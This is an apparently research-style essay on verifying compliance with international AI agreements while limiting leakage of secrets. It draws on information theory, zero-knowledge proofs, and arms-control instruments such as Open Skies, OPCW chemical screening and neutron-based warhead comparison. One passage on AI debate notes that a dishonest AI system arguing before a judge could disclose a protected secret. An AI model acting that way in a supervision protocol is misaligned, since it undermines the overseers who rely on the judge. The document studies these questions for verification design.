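Human inspectors notice things they did not come to see and may remember them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts them with computer code, which both sides can examine down to the last byte. Programmers can also write the code to store and send only what the check requires. For example, a program could count the chips in a camera image, report the number and discard the image, while an inspector counting the same chips would also see the cooling system and the guards.

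This advantage depends on the machine that runs the code. Harack thinks confidential computing, chip features that hide data while a program uses it, is probably good enough to protect commercial models. But its designers were not trying to keep out a great power, and he would not assume it can protect state secrets. By Intel's count, which Baker and colleagues cite, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in this and related security technology from Intel and AMD.

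Monitoring devices could also contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open design. The prover would scan the devices, take a random sample apart and physically limit what the rest can transmit. Human inspectors are easier to contain in some respects. The host's staff can accompany them throughout, as in nuclear inspections, and a person can memorise far less than a compromised device with an outside connection could copy.

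### How surveys rate the methods

Researchers have measured only a few of these leaks. The findings on the classifiers' accuracy, the timing of training rounds and the side channels between users come from experiments. Daley's list of what a monitor might learn is based on argument, as are the warnings about interviews and rigged sensors.

The ratings in recent surveys are also mostly judgements. Avellar and Grunewald rate methods by maturity, effectiveness and the access they require, and say they did not base the ratings on tests. Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware-level methods from published work, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

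| Method | Readiness | Access required | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | Invasive | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Inspection by fixed cameras | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Random return of chips | Novel | Relatively invasive | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Location from signal delay | Novel | Not invasive | Avellar and Grunewald |
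| Audit of usage and billing records | Novel | Relatively invasive | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection | Not rated | Ansari |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development | Not rated | Ansari |

The access ratings reflect how far a verifier must get into a site or its systems, not how much it learns. For example, timing a chip's replies counts as "not invasive", although it can reveal the chip's location, which a military might regard as secret. Avellar and Grunewald were also writing mainly about a government checking on its own country's exports, not about two rivals inspecting each other.

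Some of the most intrusive methods are also the most ready to use. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, while the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed need years of research and development. They also say that greater access can often make up for missing technology. Two rivals that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusion than two that could wait for better tools.

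## How much a restricted claim reveals

Even if the two sides kept inspectors, records and counterexamples out of a check and the verifier received only the answer, the verifier would still learn something, because a check from which it learned nothing would be pointless. Information theory can measure how much the verifier learns and separate what it asked about from whatever else it learned.

### The information in an answer

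A bit is the information someone gains from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. An answer with k possible values carries at most log2 k bits. A verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" therefore carries at most one bit, and a grade on a four-point scale carries at most two.

The average depends on what the verifier expected. An answer to which it gave a probability of p carries log2(1/p) bits, so a surprising answer carries more than an expected one. Weighting each possible answer by its probability gives the expected information, called entropy:

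H = p1 × log2(1/p1) + p2 × log2(1/p2) + ...

If the verifier already thinks compliance is 95% likely, "compliant" gives it about 0.074 bits of information and "not compliant" about 4.32. The average is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. The average would be 1 bit if the verifier thought compliance was 50% likely, and about 0.08 bits at 99%.

A verifier who is already 100% certain that a claim is true learns nothing from checking it, and so gains no assurance. Bucknall and colleagues propose restricting claims to those "already known to all parties". That phrase must therefore mean claims that the prover has already declared but whose truth is still in doubt.

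The same instrument can leak very different amounts to different people. Heusser and Malacaria (2010) give the example of a program that compares a guess with a password in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*. If the password is a random 64-bit string, the program's yes-or-no answer reveals about 3.5 × 10^-18 bits on average. If an attacker already knows enough that the guess has an even chance of being right, the answer reveals a full bit. A prover rarely knows what a rival already believes, so it can't calculate the average leak, but it can rely on the maximum, which is log2 k bits for k possible answers.

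Heusser and Malacaria used that maximum to test real software with a model checker. To check whether a program could leak more than one bit, they searched for three secret values that produced three different outputs. If no such values existed, the program could give at most two outputs and so leak at most one bit per run. They applied the method to four known flaws in the Linux operating system, in code up to 237 lines long, and proved for three of them that the official patch stopped the leak.

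Formal verification is still far from handling a leading AI model, but the two sides could use it to check the small program that turns measurements into an answer. This could protect the prover by confirming that the program has only the agreed outputs. The proof would not cover other ways information could leak, such as through how long the program takes to run.

### Measuring excess leakage

Let S be a secret, C whether the claim is true, and A the answer, including anything else the verifier receives with it. Excess leakage is then:

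I(S; A | C) = H(S | C) − H(S | A, C)

The first term is the verifier's remaining uncertainty about the secret once it knows whether the claim is true. The second is its uncertainty once it has also seen the answer. Their difference is called conditional mutual information, and *On the Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Secure Function Evaluation* (2012) gives its general definition. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a similar measure for what a verifier learns about matters outside its task, but conditions on the task's input rather than on the truth of the claim.

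Suppose the limit on a training run is 10^26 operations. The verifier thinks the run used 2, 4, 8 or 16 × 10^25 operations and gives each figure a probability of 25%, so its uncertainty is two bits. Only the largest figure exceeds the limit.

| What the verifier receives | Information about the run's size | Excess leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run was within the limit | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| Whether it was under half the limit, between half and the full limit, or over it | 1.5 bits | 0.69 bits |
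| The exact figure | 2 bits | 1.19 bits |

Excess leakage is zero in the first row because the answer depends only on whether the claim is true. Once the verifier knows C, the answer can't change its beliefs about S, so the two terms in the formula are equal. This holds for every secret, including a property of the model that nobody has discovered, and whatever other information the verifier has.

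The condition is strict. If the notice of compliance takes longer to arrive after a large run than after a small one, the delay is part of A, so A depends on more than C. Random errors reveal nothing extra as long as their probability also depends only on C. But if an instrument gives more false alarms with one type of chip than with another, an alarm is evidence about which type is in use.

Even with zero excess leakage, the claim itself still reveals 0.81 bits, and collateral inference can start from those. Cryptographers make the same distinction when several parties compute a joint result from private inputs. According to *Lower Bounds for Quantum Secure Function Evaluation Reductions* (2024), such a protocol counts as secure if a dishonest party learns nothing beyond what it could work out from its own input and output, so the definition does not protect what the output reveals.

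### Why the questions must be fixed

Repeated yes-or-no questions can pin down the size of a training run, just as they narrowed the range for the small network's maximum output, if the verifier may choose each question after hearing the last answer. Suppose it knows only that a run used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and the true figure is 3.1 × 10^25. The verifier asks whether the run exceeded certain thresholds, each time halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale:

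| Threshold | Did the run exceed it? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | No | 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 3.16 × 10^25 | No | 10^25 to 3.16 × 10^25 |
| 1.78 × 10^25 | Yes | 1.78 to 3.16 × 10^25 |
| 2.37 × 10^25 | Yes | 2.37 to 3.16 × 10^25 |
| 2.74 × 10^25 | Yes | 2.74 to 3.16 × 10^25 |

Five answers have narrowed a hundredfold range to a factor of about 1.15. If the verifier had asked about 10^26 all five times, it would have learned nothing after the first answer, provided the answers were accurate. If the parties had instead fixed five different thresholds in advance, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the thresholds would have divided the range into six parts, and the answers would have located the run within a factor of about 2.15.

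Intermediate answers leak information even if the parties care only about the final one. *Spruce* (2026), which describes a system for searching a private database on outside servers, compares two ways of choosing the closest matches. One uses a binary search and reveals each threshold it tries and how many entries fall within it, all of which the paper counts as leakage. The other reveals only the final threshold and the matches, so it leaks less whenever both methods reach the same result.

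An agreement on AI could therefore fix the thresholds as well as the subject of the claim, and forbid the verifier from changing them in response to an answer. It would also have to define what counts as the same run. Otherwise the verifier could ask about a whole run, then about its first half, and so on.

Even when the questions are fixed, the answers reveal more as they accumulate. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, estimate this leakage for a system in which banks prove to supervisors that their lending models meet certain standards. Each quarter, a bank would publish a pass or a fail for each standard. With ten standards, that makes 40 answers a year, which together leak at most 40 bits.

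Uddin and colleagues describe this as an upper bound and say they have not analyzed it rigorously. Forty yes-or-no answers have 2^40 possible combinations, so they carry at most 40 bits however they are related. The paper is therefore wrong to suggest that someone who examined all the answers together might learn more. Answers about the same model usually overlap, which makes the true figure lower. More importantly, the bound fails if the bank publishes the measured values instead of passes and fails. Uddin and colleagues say the bank would then need to add carefully chosen random noise to the values.

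Forty bits are enough to single out one possibility among about a trillion, though they are negligible next to the billions of bits in a large model's weights. A verifier free to choose its thresholds could use ten yes-or-no answers on each of four quantities and locate each one within about 0.5% of its value, even if each could initially lie anywhere in a hundredfold range.

### When one bit is the secret

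The number of bits leaked does not measure how much the information matters. Suppose a government has no idea whether its rival has trained a model larger than its own. A yes or no would give it one bit, which might be what it most wanted to know. A truthful "compliant" under a cap on training can be just as valuable, because it shows that the prover has no model in reserve that is larger than the cap allows. Excess leakage is zero here because the information follows from the claim itself, so no instrument can hide it. A state that cannot risk revealing this has to negotiate a different claim.

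Averages can also make a dangerous instrument look safe. Imagine two faulty devices that handle a secret 64-bit key:

- One device always reveals the last eight bits of the key. An attacker still has only about one chance in 7 × 10^16 of guessing the rest.
- The other device reveals the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise reports only that they are not. An attacker has one chance in eight of getting everything.

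Both devices leak about eight bits on average. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that such averages mislead because they suit a communication channel that people use many times, whereas an adversary may see only one output. An alternative measure, min-entropy leakage, is based on how much the output improves the adversary's chance of guessing the secret.

The paper also cites a theorem that limits the leak however guesses are scored. It implies that an answer with two possible values can at most double the adversary's expected success. That is harmless if the adversary started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, but an adversary who started with an even chance could become certain.

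### Refusals, faults and wording

A prover that declines to answer a sensitive question can reveal the answer by refusing. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* give the example of a database that holds three secret numbers and refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for their sum and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest and is refused. If the largest were 7, the database could have answered, because the user still would not know which number was which. It must refuse only if the largest is 5, because all three must then be 5. The user can therefore infer all three numbers from the refusal.

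A refusal can also reveal more when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the secret numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the database must not let anyone locate a number to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two must lie between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

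The solution is to decide on refusals without looking at the secret. In the first example, the database would check every set of numbers that adds up to 15. In one of those sets the largest number would reveal the rest, so the database would refuse the question whatever the real numbers were. The user could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. However, the database also refuses many harmless questions. For an AI agreement, this suggests listing in advance the questions that a state may decline, and having it decline them every time. If a laboratory instead certified nine runs and declined to discuss the tenth, the refusal would draw attention to that run.

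Faults can also reveal information, especially if the verifier can cause them. Suppose a program adds up the computation in a laboratory's training runs and reports only whether the total exceeds a yearly quota. The laboratory has complied, so the answer should be "no". If the verifier secretly made the program count one run twice and the answer changed to "yes", it would learn that the run was larger than the unused part of the quota.

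The verifier might also build the fault into the equipment. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider an inspector-supplied device that can report only "pass" or "fail". They warn that a dishonest inspector could design it to answer a different question without the host's knowledge. For example, a device supposedly built to check a computing total might instead report "fail" whenever it detected a certain chip design. The output would still be a single bit, but it would reveal whether that design was present rather than the result of the agreed check.

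Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a mismatch between a record and its cryptographic fingerprint does not show whether somebody cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit, or the checking software made a mistake. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, until they establish the cause. But a verifier able to provoke mismatches could use them to obtain disclosures, so the agreement might need to limit how often either side can start the procedure.

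Some information leaks before any check, while the parties are still negotiating the claim. The economist Rasmusen gives the example of a professional athlete who asks an employer for extra health insurance. The employer may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the athlete is unwell and offer a lower salary. Similarly, a state that insists on a cap of 3 × 10^26 operations when everyone else proposes 10^26 may reveal the size of the run it is planning. If the state demands an exemption for one type of chip, its rivals will wonder how it uses those chips.

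Saying nothing can also leak information. Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling*, shows with a mathematical model that leaving terms out of a contract can signal private information when terms are costly to write or enforce. She also finds that contracts are less complete when one side has private information than when both know everything. Rivals with much to hide may therefore end up with vaguer claims, which are harder to check.

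One precaution is to choose thresholds that are not tied to any particular system. The United States has done this with a 500-gram threshold for detecting uranium-235 in nuclear weapon components. In *Declassification Determination* (Eckroade), a US official allowed researchers working on verification technology to use and publish the figure, while measurements of actual components remained classified. The need for a formal decision shows that the wording of a claim can be secret even before anyone has measured anything.

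### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

If the answer should depend only on whether the claim is true, the prover needs a way to support the claim without handing over the evidence. Cryptographers usually start with a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the data. It must be hiding, meaning the verifier can't work out the data from it, and binding, meaning the prover can't later claim to have committed to different data.

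A common way to commit to data is to apply a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. It must be practically impossible to find two inputs with the same output. The prover must also add a long random number to the data before computing the string. If it committed to the word "red" without one, the verifier could compute the strings for "red", "blue" and "green" and see which matched. To open the commitment, the prover reveals the data and the random number, and the verifier computes the string again.

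A zero-knowledge proof can use commitments to convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose a map has ten borders between its regions, and the prover claims to have coloured it in three colours so that no two neighbours match. It wants to prove this without showing the colouring. The two sides repeat these steps:

1. The prover swaps the colours at random, so that everything red might become blue and everything blue might become green.
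2. It makes a separate commitment to the colour of each region.
3. The verifier picks one border.
4. The prover opens the commitments for the two regions on either side, and the verifier checks that their colours differ.

Such a proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier. Here, a prover with a valid colouring passes every round.

The proof must also be sound, meaning a prover with a false claim almost always fails. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border separates two regions of the same colour, and the verifier has at least a one-in-ten chance of picking such a border in each round. The chance that the prover passes 100 rounds is therefore at most 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000.

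The last requirement is zero knowledge, which cryptographers define by simulation. In each round the verifier sees two different colours, chosen at random, and a set of commitments it cannot read. A program without access to the colouring could convincingly imitate this. It would guess which border the verifier would pick, commit to two different random colours there and to anything elsewhere, and restart the round if it guessed wrong. Since the verifier could have generated the whole exchange without the prover, it can't have learned anything about the colouring from it.

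Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that, given secure commitments, the same can be done for any claim whose evidence a computer can check in a reasonable time. "The run behind this commitment used fewer than 10^26 operations" is such a claim, although proofs about large models still take a lot of computation.

Physical inspections can follow the same logic, and researchers have designed such protocols for checking nuclear warheads. Philippe and colleagues' definition of perfect zero knowledge for these inspections matches the measure of excess leakage. It requires any two objects that satisfy the claim to produce each possible observation with the same probability. An observer then cannot tell which object was inspected, so excess leakage is zero whenever the claim is true.

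### What the guarantee leaves out

A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence for a statement but not the statement itself. If a laboratory proves that "a run on 10,000 chips lasting 90 days stayed below the limit", it discloses the number of chips and the length of the run. A better statement would keep both figures hidden in the commitment. Uddin and colleagues make the same distinction in their work on banks. Their proofs hide individual loan records, but zero knowledge does not limit what the public totals reveal about the data as a whole. Even if each proof is flawless, a series of them can also add up to a measurement, as the five thresholds did.

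Philippe and colleagues point out that the guarantee protects the prover only if the prover follows the protocol and the claim is true. In the map example, a prover with an invalid colouring might have to open two commitments that both contain "red". The verifier would learn that the claim was false and where the colouring failed. A state that expects to comply may accept this, but an honest state that makes a mistake could expose secrets in the same way.

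A valid proof also doesn't show that the prover committed to the right data. In the system that Uddin and colleagues describe, a supervisor picks the loan records at random so that the bank can't choose favourable ones. They note that the bank could still remove unfavourable ones before the supervisor makes the selection. They propose that the bank commit to the full set of records beforehand, when it files them with regulators, but they have not yet built this into the system. Similarly, an AI laboratory could give a valid proof about its declared runs and leave out a secret one.

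Finally, the simulation argument covers only the messages in the protocol, not side channels such as the time a computer takes to produce the proof. The prover has to deal with those separately, for example by sending every proof at a fixed time.

### Checks that need an outside judge

Chiesa and colleagues published a proof in October 2026 that no zero-knowledge method covers every check that relies on an outside source. The proof also shows where the difficulty lies.

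A hypothetical table has a row for every possible molecule and a column for each of m tests, with a zero wherever the molecule passed the test. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test, but keeps secret which one. Anyone may look up an entry, but must give the outside source the molecule's structure to do so. The table has 2^m rows of random entries, so a verifier searching by trial and error would have almost no chance of finding a molecule that passed every test.

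Now suppose no such molecule exists. A dishonest prover picks a row at random, pretends that all its entries are zero, and otherwise behaves exactly like an honest prover. A verifier that never looks up an entry in this row sees nothing unusual and accepts the false claim. But until the verifier looks there, it can't distinguish a dishonest prover from an honest one, so to catch the cheat it must sometimes look up an entry in the honest prover's row too. To do that it needs the structure of the molecule, which is the secret.

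The problem comes from what the verifier has to ask, so more computing time does not solve it. Chiesa and colleagues show that the conflict also remains under a weaker privacy requirement, which lets the verifier learn part of the secret but not obtain the whole secret or another one that would pass the same check.

The result extends to debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. If both systems know the secret, the dishonest one can disclose it. If only the honest one knows it, the argument about the table applies again, and no general method can keep the secret from both the opponent and the judge.

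The result does not rule out zero knowledge for any particular check. It assumes that the test results are independent and random. But real molecules with similar structures often behave alike, and a protocol might be able to exploit those patterns.

Signatures avoid the problem by having the prover, rather than the verifier, consult the source. Each answer comes with a digital signature that covers both the question and the answer. The prover then proves, in zero knowledge, that it holds properly signed answers that support the claim. The verifier needs only the matching public key and never has to name the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues assume only that secure hash functions exist, and the verifier can check the proof quickly.

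The signer sees the questions. It must answer them honestly and protect its signing key, because anyone who stole the key could certify false answers. If the source is a database or another AI model, Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could do the signing. Two rival states would then have to agree on who builds the hardware and how each can inspect it.

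## Instruments fixed in advance in arms control

Rival states have often had to agree on who builds a measuring instrument and how the other side may inspect it. The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) sets rules for aircraft that photograph another country's territory. Inspectors of chemical plants can use software that names only the chemicals on an agreed list. Physicists have designed ways to compare nuclear warheads without recording what is inside them. In each case, the parties decide what an instrument may reveal before they use it on anything secret.

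### The Open Skies Treaty

Treaty members may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, up to a yearly quota for each country. The aircraft may carry only four types of sensor. For each type, the treaty limits the ground resolution, the smallest distance between two objects at which the sensor still shows them as separate. For scale, the last column of the table divides a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide into squares with sides equal to the limit.

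| Sensor | Sharpest resolution allowed | Squares covering a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Panoramic and framing cameras | 30 centimetres | About 270 |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | About 270 |
| Infrared line scanners | 50 centimetres | About 100 |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 metres | About 3 |

With 270 squares, a photograph shows enough of the outline for an analyst to tell a tank from a truck and count the vehicles in a depot, but it does not show serial numbers. The infrared scanner can show which vehicles are warm, perhaps because someone has just driven them. Radar works at night and through cloud, but a tank appears on it only as a small patch. None of the sensors shows what is inside a building.

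The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that commercial satellite images are available at 25 centimetres, slightly sharper than the treaty allows. A country that can buy such images learns little more from the cameras, which makes the flights easier for a host to tolerate.

A camera shows finer detail from lower down. One that resolves 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres would resolve about 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres, so each camera has a minimum height. The host may forbid its use if bad weather forces the aircraft below that height. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the aircraft may not circle over one place or cross its own path. It may not carry equipment for recording electronic signals. Covers block the sensors on the way to and from the host's territory, and only someone outside the aircraft can remove them.

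Before a state may use a type of aircraft for observation flights, the other members have the right to examine it. The treaty's annexes, which open with *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, set out the procedure. Each member may send up to four experts, who have three eight-hour periods to study the aircraft and its sensors on the ground. The aircraft then flies over a target painted with black and white bars of different widths. The width of the narrowest bar the experts can make out on the film is the camera's resolution. If the experts cannot agree on the results, the state may not use the aircraft for these flights until they do.

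Members examine only one aircraft of each type, so a state could later arrive in another of that type with different equipment. To prevent this, the host may spend up to eight hours before a flight checking that the aircraft matches the type the members approved. Its inspectors may use X-rays and ultrasound to look for hidden devices.

The host may also insist on supplying the aircraft itself. This removes the risk that the visitors have hidden a sensor on board, but the host could fit poor sensors, so the treaty sets a minimum sensor quality as well as a maximum. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the host's aircraft must carry all four types of sensor at the sharpest resolution allowed, except that its radar resolution may be as coarse as six metres. The visitors may inspect the sensors before take-off and put a representative at every sensor station.

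The host gets at least 72 hours' notice of a visit. This gives it time to suspend sensitive exercises, although it cannot put any area off limits (Congressional Research Service, 2016). The notice would also give a host time to hide forbidden items under a roof.

The film stays on board until the flight is over, and nobody may transmit images from the air. Officials from one side watch the other side develop the film, and both can have a copy. The host then knows exactly which pictures the visitors took and can more easily work out what they might infer. Any other member may also ask for copies.

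That sharing rule caused trouble when members began to leave. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020), Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave notice in May 2020 that the United States would withdraw, citing concerns about Russian compliance, while Russia denied any violation. RFE/RL (2020) reported that the withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. The research institute SIPRI records that Russia then asked the remaining members, many of them American allies, to promise that they would not pass images of Russia to the United States and would allow flights over American bases on their territory.

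Russia did not get the guarantees it wanted and left the treaty on 18 December 2021. In *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021), the ministry blames Washington for the breakdown and counts 1,580 flights under the treaty, 646 of them conducted by Russia. Russia's demand about the images concerned who would receive them, so limiting the cameras could not have met it.

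### Software that reports only listed chemicals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. When its inspectors take samples at an ordinary chemical plant, they look for undeclared "scheduled" chemicals, those listed in the convention. The company wants to hide everything else in the sample because it might reveal how the company makes its products.

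The commission that prepared the OPCW's work foresaw this conflict. According to *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis*, the commission decided that the inspectors' equipment must be able to identify chemicals relevant to an inspection and suppress any sign of other chemicals.

In *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, Forman and Gregg (2014) describe how this works. A plant employee takes the sample, and the inspectors put a tiny amount of it into an instrument that combines two techniques:

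1. A gas chromatograph separates the mixture, so that its compounds come out one after another.
2. A mass spectrometer breaks up each compound and records the masses of the pieces. The resulting pattern serves as a fingerprint.
3. A program called AMDIS compares each fingerprint with the OPCW's own database, which covers more than 5,000 compounds.
4. The screen shows only the compounds that match an entry.

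If a sample contains 40 compounds and one of them is in the database, the inspectors see one name, but the instrument has still measured the other 39. The company therefore depends on the software to hide them and on the inspectors not to take the raw data away.

This protection weakens the check. The OPCW acknowledges that the restricted mode may prevent analysts from fully identifying what is in a sample. It also warns that the database may lack the chemical a plant is making, and that a false match could have far-reaching political consequences. Some fingerprints are hard to tell apart. Forman and Gregg show two nerve agents whose strongest signals are identical, so the software has to rely on small differences. An analyst who doubted a match might want to look at the rest of the sample, but the restricted mode prevents this.

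New chemicals are another problem, because a program that searches for about 5,000 known compounds will not recognise a new poison. Forman and Gregg report that chemists had registered more than 110 million compounds and sequences since negotiators drew up the convention's lists in 1993.

Not every instrument can protect secrets in this way. Forman and Gregg list hand-held and portable devices that are faster or easier to carry, but the OPCW had not set them up to work in restricted mode, so a company that wanted confidentiality would have to accept the slower, bulkier machine.

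The restriction also depends on the kind of inspection. In routine inspections, the OPCW's analysis is limited to scheduled chemicals, but this limit does not apply when a state is accused of using chemical weapons.

Samples can also leave the site. The inspectors divide each one into eight portions, use two on site, give one to the inspected state and keep five in case outside laboratories need to test them. The state can use its portion to dispute a result. But anyone who holds a sample can analyse it with any equipment, so the software protects the company only as long as trusted people hold the other portions.

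### Attribute and template tests for warheads

Past nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could check by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a closed container held a real warhead. Radiation measurements can help, but they also reveal the warhead's design.

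*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) compares two kinds of test that researchers have developed. An attribute test checks whether an object has certain agreed properties, such as more than a minimum mass of plutonium. A template test checks whether the object gives the same measurements as a reference object that both sides accept as a real warhead.

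Governments have generally preferred attribute tests, which need no reference warhead. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system that would confirm that plutonium was present, that it met a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes was within set limits.

The weakness of attribute tests is that the host knows exactly what it has to fake. Suppose the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms of plutonium and a warhead contains 4. The host could remove almost half of the plutonium and still pass. Raising the minimum to 3.9 kilograms would catch this, but it would also reveal to the inspector almost exactly how much plutonium the warhead contains.

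A template test avoids this choice because nobody has to specify a number. It can also distinguish one type of warhead from another and detect missing material. But the test relies on a genuine reference. If the host supplied a fake one, every other fake of the same kind would pass.

### Information barriers and the double problem of trust

Either test can use an information barrier, which is equipment that takes the secret measurement, analyses it and shows the inspector only an agreed result. This is typically a green light if the object passed and a red light if it failed.

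Both sides then have a reason to distrust the device. The host must check that it leaks nothing, for example through a hidden transmitter or small delays before the light comes on, which Glaser and colleagues call certification. The inspector must check that nobody has rigged it to show green for a fake, which they call authentication.

The host may suspect that a measuring device brought by the inspector is a spying tool, and the inspector may suspect that one supplied by the host is rigged. The inspector would like to take the device apart after the measurement, but by then it has handled classified data, so the host will usually refuse.

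Philippe, Glaser and others examine this problem in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a verification workshop. They discuss hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit that a host could insert while designing, manufacturing, assembling or shipping the device.

Random selection offers some protection against rigging. Suppose the host delivers ten copies of a circuit, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. A host that rigs one copy succeeds only if the inspector picks it, a one-in-ten chance. Otherwise, the rigged copy is among the nine taken apart. If the host rigs two or more, the inspector will always take at least one of them apart.

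This calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a Trojan. The INMM paper cites work showing that someone can alter a circuit by changing only the dopants, the traces of other elements that control how a chip conducts electricity. At the time, inspectors had no reliable way to detect such a change. Another Trojan might activate only at a certain temperature, so that the circuit works correctly in the inspector's laboratory but not during the measurement.

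The paper says strong information barriers are possible and cites one that Britain and Norway developed together. But it also says that no electronic barrier is likely to convince a truly sceptical host and inspector.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

Glaser and colleagues wanted to remove the need for a barrier by never recording the secret in readable form. Their method fires neutrons through a warhead at detectors behind it. Dense or thick parts stop more neutrons, so the counts at the detectors would normally form an image of the warhead, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host preloads the detectors with counts.

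In the 2012 version, the host gives the two detectors in each pair identical random counts. The inspector opens most of the pairs to confirm that the counts match, then uses a remaining pair to measure the reference warhead and the object under test. Each detector keeps only part of its total, so its final reading looks random. The difference between the two readings shows whether the objects match.

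In the later version, in the INMM proceedings, the host instead preloads each detector with a complement, which is an agreed total minus the number of neutrons the reference warhead should let through to that detector. If the object matches the reference, every detector ends up near the agreed total, and the image is flat.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The two sides agree on the total. One option is the number of neutrons that would arrive with nothing in the way, so that the preload never has to be negative.
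2. The host presents the reference warhead, the object under test and two sets of preloaded detectors. It does not reveal the preloads.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set goes with which object.
4. After the measurement, the inspector checks that both images are flat.

Suppose the agreed total for one detector is 1,000. The reference warhead lets about 380 neutrons through to the detector, so an honest host preloads about 620 in both sets. Each object adds about 380, so the inspector sees about 1,000 both times, whichever set is used with which object. If the warhead let 700 neutrons through, the host would preload 300 and the total would still be 1,000.

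Now suppose the object under test is a fake that lets 470 neutrons through. The host could try to hide this by preparing a special preload of 530 for the fake. But it does not know which object the inspector will pair with it:

| Object | Neutrons let through | Preload prepared for it | Total with that preload | Total if the inspector swaps the preloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead | 380 | 620 | 1,000 | 910 |
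| Fake | 470 | 530 | 1,000 | 1,090 |

The host has a 50% chance of escaping detection. If the two sides repeat the procedure five times with fresh preloads and random choices, the chance falls to one in 32, or about 3%.

In practice, neutron counts vary by chance. The standard deviation of a count is its square root, so readings around 1,000 typically vary by about 32. A reading of 1,090 is suspicious, but about one reading in 200 from a genuine item will be as far from 1,000. The INMM paper simulates an array of 367 detectors, which would have one or two such readings by chance. The inspector therefore has to look for more outliers than chance would produce, or for outliers next to one another. Longer measurements also help, because with ten times as many neutrons the agreed total would be 10,000 and the fake would give 10,900, about nine standard deviations above it.

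The random variation could leak the secret. If the host always preloaded exactly 620, only the 380 neutrons from the warhead would vary, and their standard deviation would be about 19 rather than 32. An inspector who saw many readings could measure the standard deviation and square it to recover the secret number.

To prevent this, the host makes the preload vary the way a neutron count does. The sum then has an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32, however the total is split between preload and warhead, so all matching objects produce the same distribution of results. This is the condition for zero excess leakage.

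The detectors need no electronics. One type is made of tiny liquid droplets in a gel. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which may last for years. A bubble from the preload looks the same as one from the measurement. If the image is flat, the detectors contain nothing secret, so the inspector can take them away and test whether they worked. The inspector normally couldn't do this with an information barrier.

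### Tests and criticisms

The designers first tested their methods in computer simulations. In the 2012 study, the comparison showed when 800 grams of plutonium had been removed from a simplified warhead component, and it distinguished plutonium from lead. In the later simulations, an agreed total of 1,000 per detector was enough to show when a lot of material had been removed or lead had replaced tungsten, but small changes in one place are harder to find.

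Laboratory tests have used harmless objects. NTI's *Information Protection & Information Barriers*, a bibliography, lists an experimental demonstration that the Princeton team presented in 2014. The team published an experiment in 2016 that used bubble detectors to compare arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. Tests on metal cubes can show that the physics works, but not that two governments would accept the method for real warheads.

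Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops and tests American nuclear weapons technology, reviewed the design in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* in 2015. They praised the inspector's last-minute choice, which can build confidence even if the host keeps control of the equipment. They also liked that a successful measurement leaves the detectors safe to examine. But they doubted that the design was zero-knowledge in the cryptographic sense, and they found several practical problems.

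The most basic problem is establishing that the reference warhead is genuine. The measurements can't do this, because they show only that the objects are alike, and all of them could be empty containers. The designers suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile, where a fake would be risky for a state to keep. Inspectors would then have to track it continuously, because the method needs that same warhead at later inspections.

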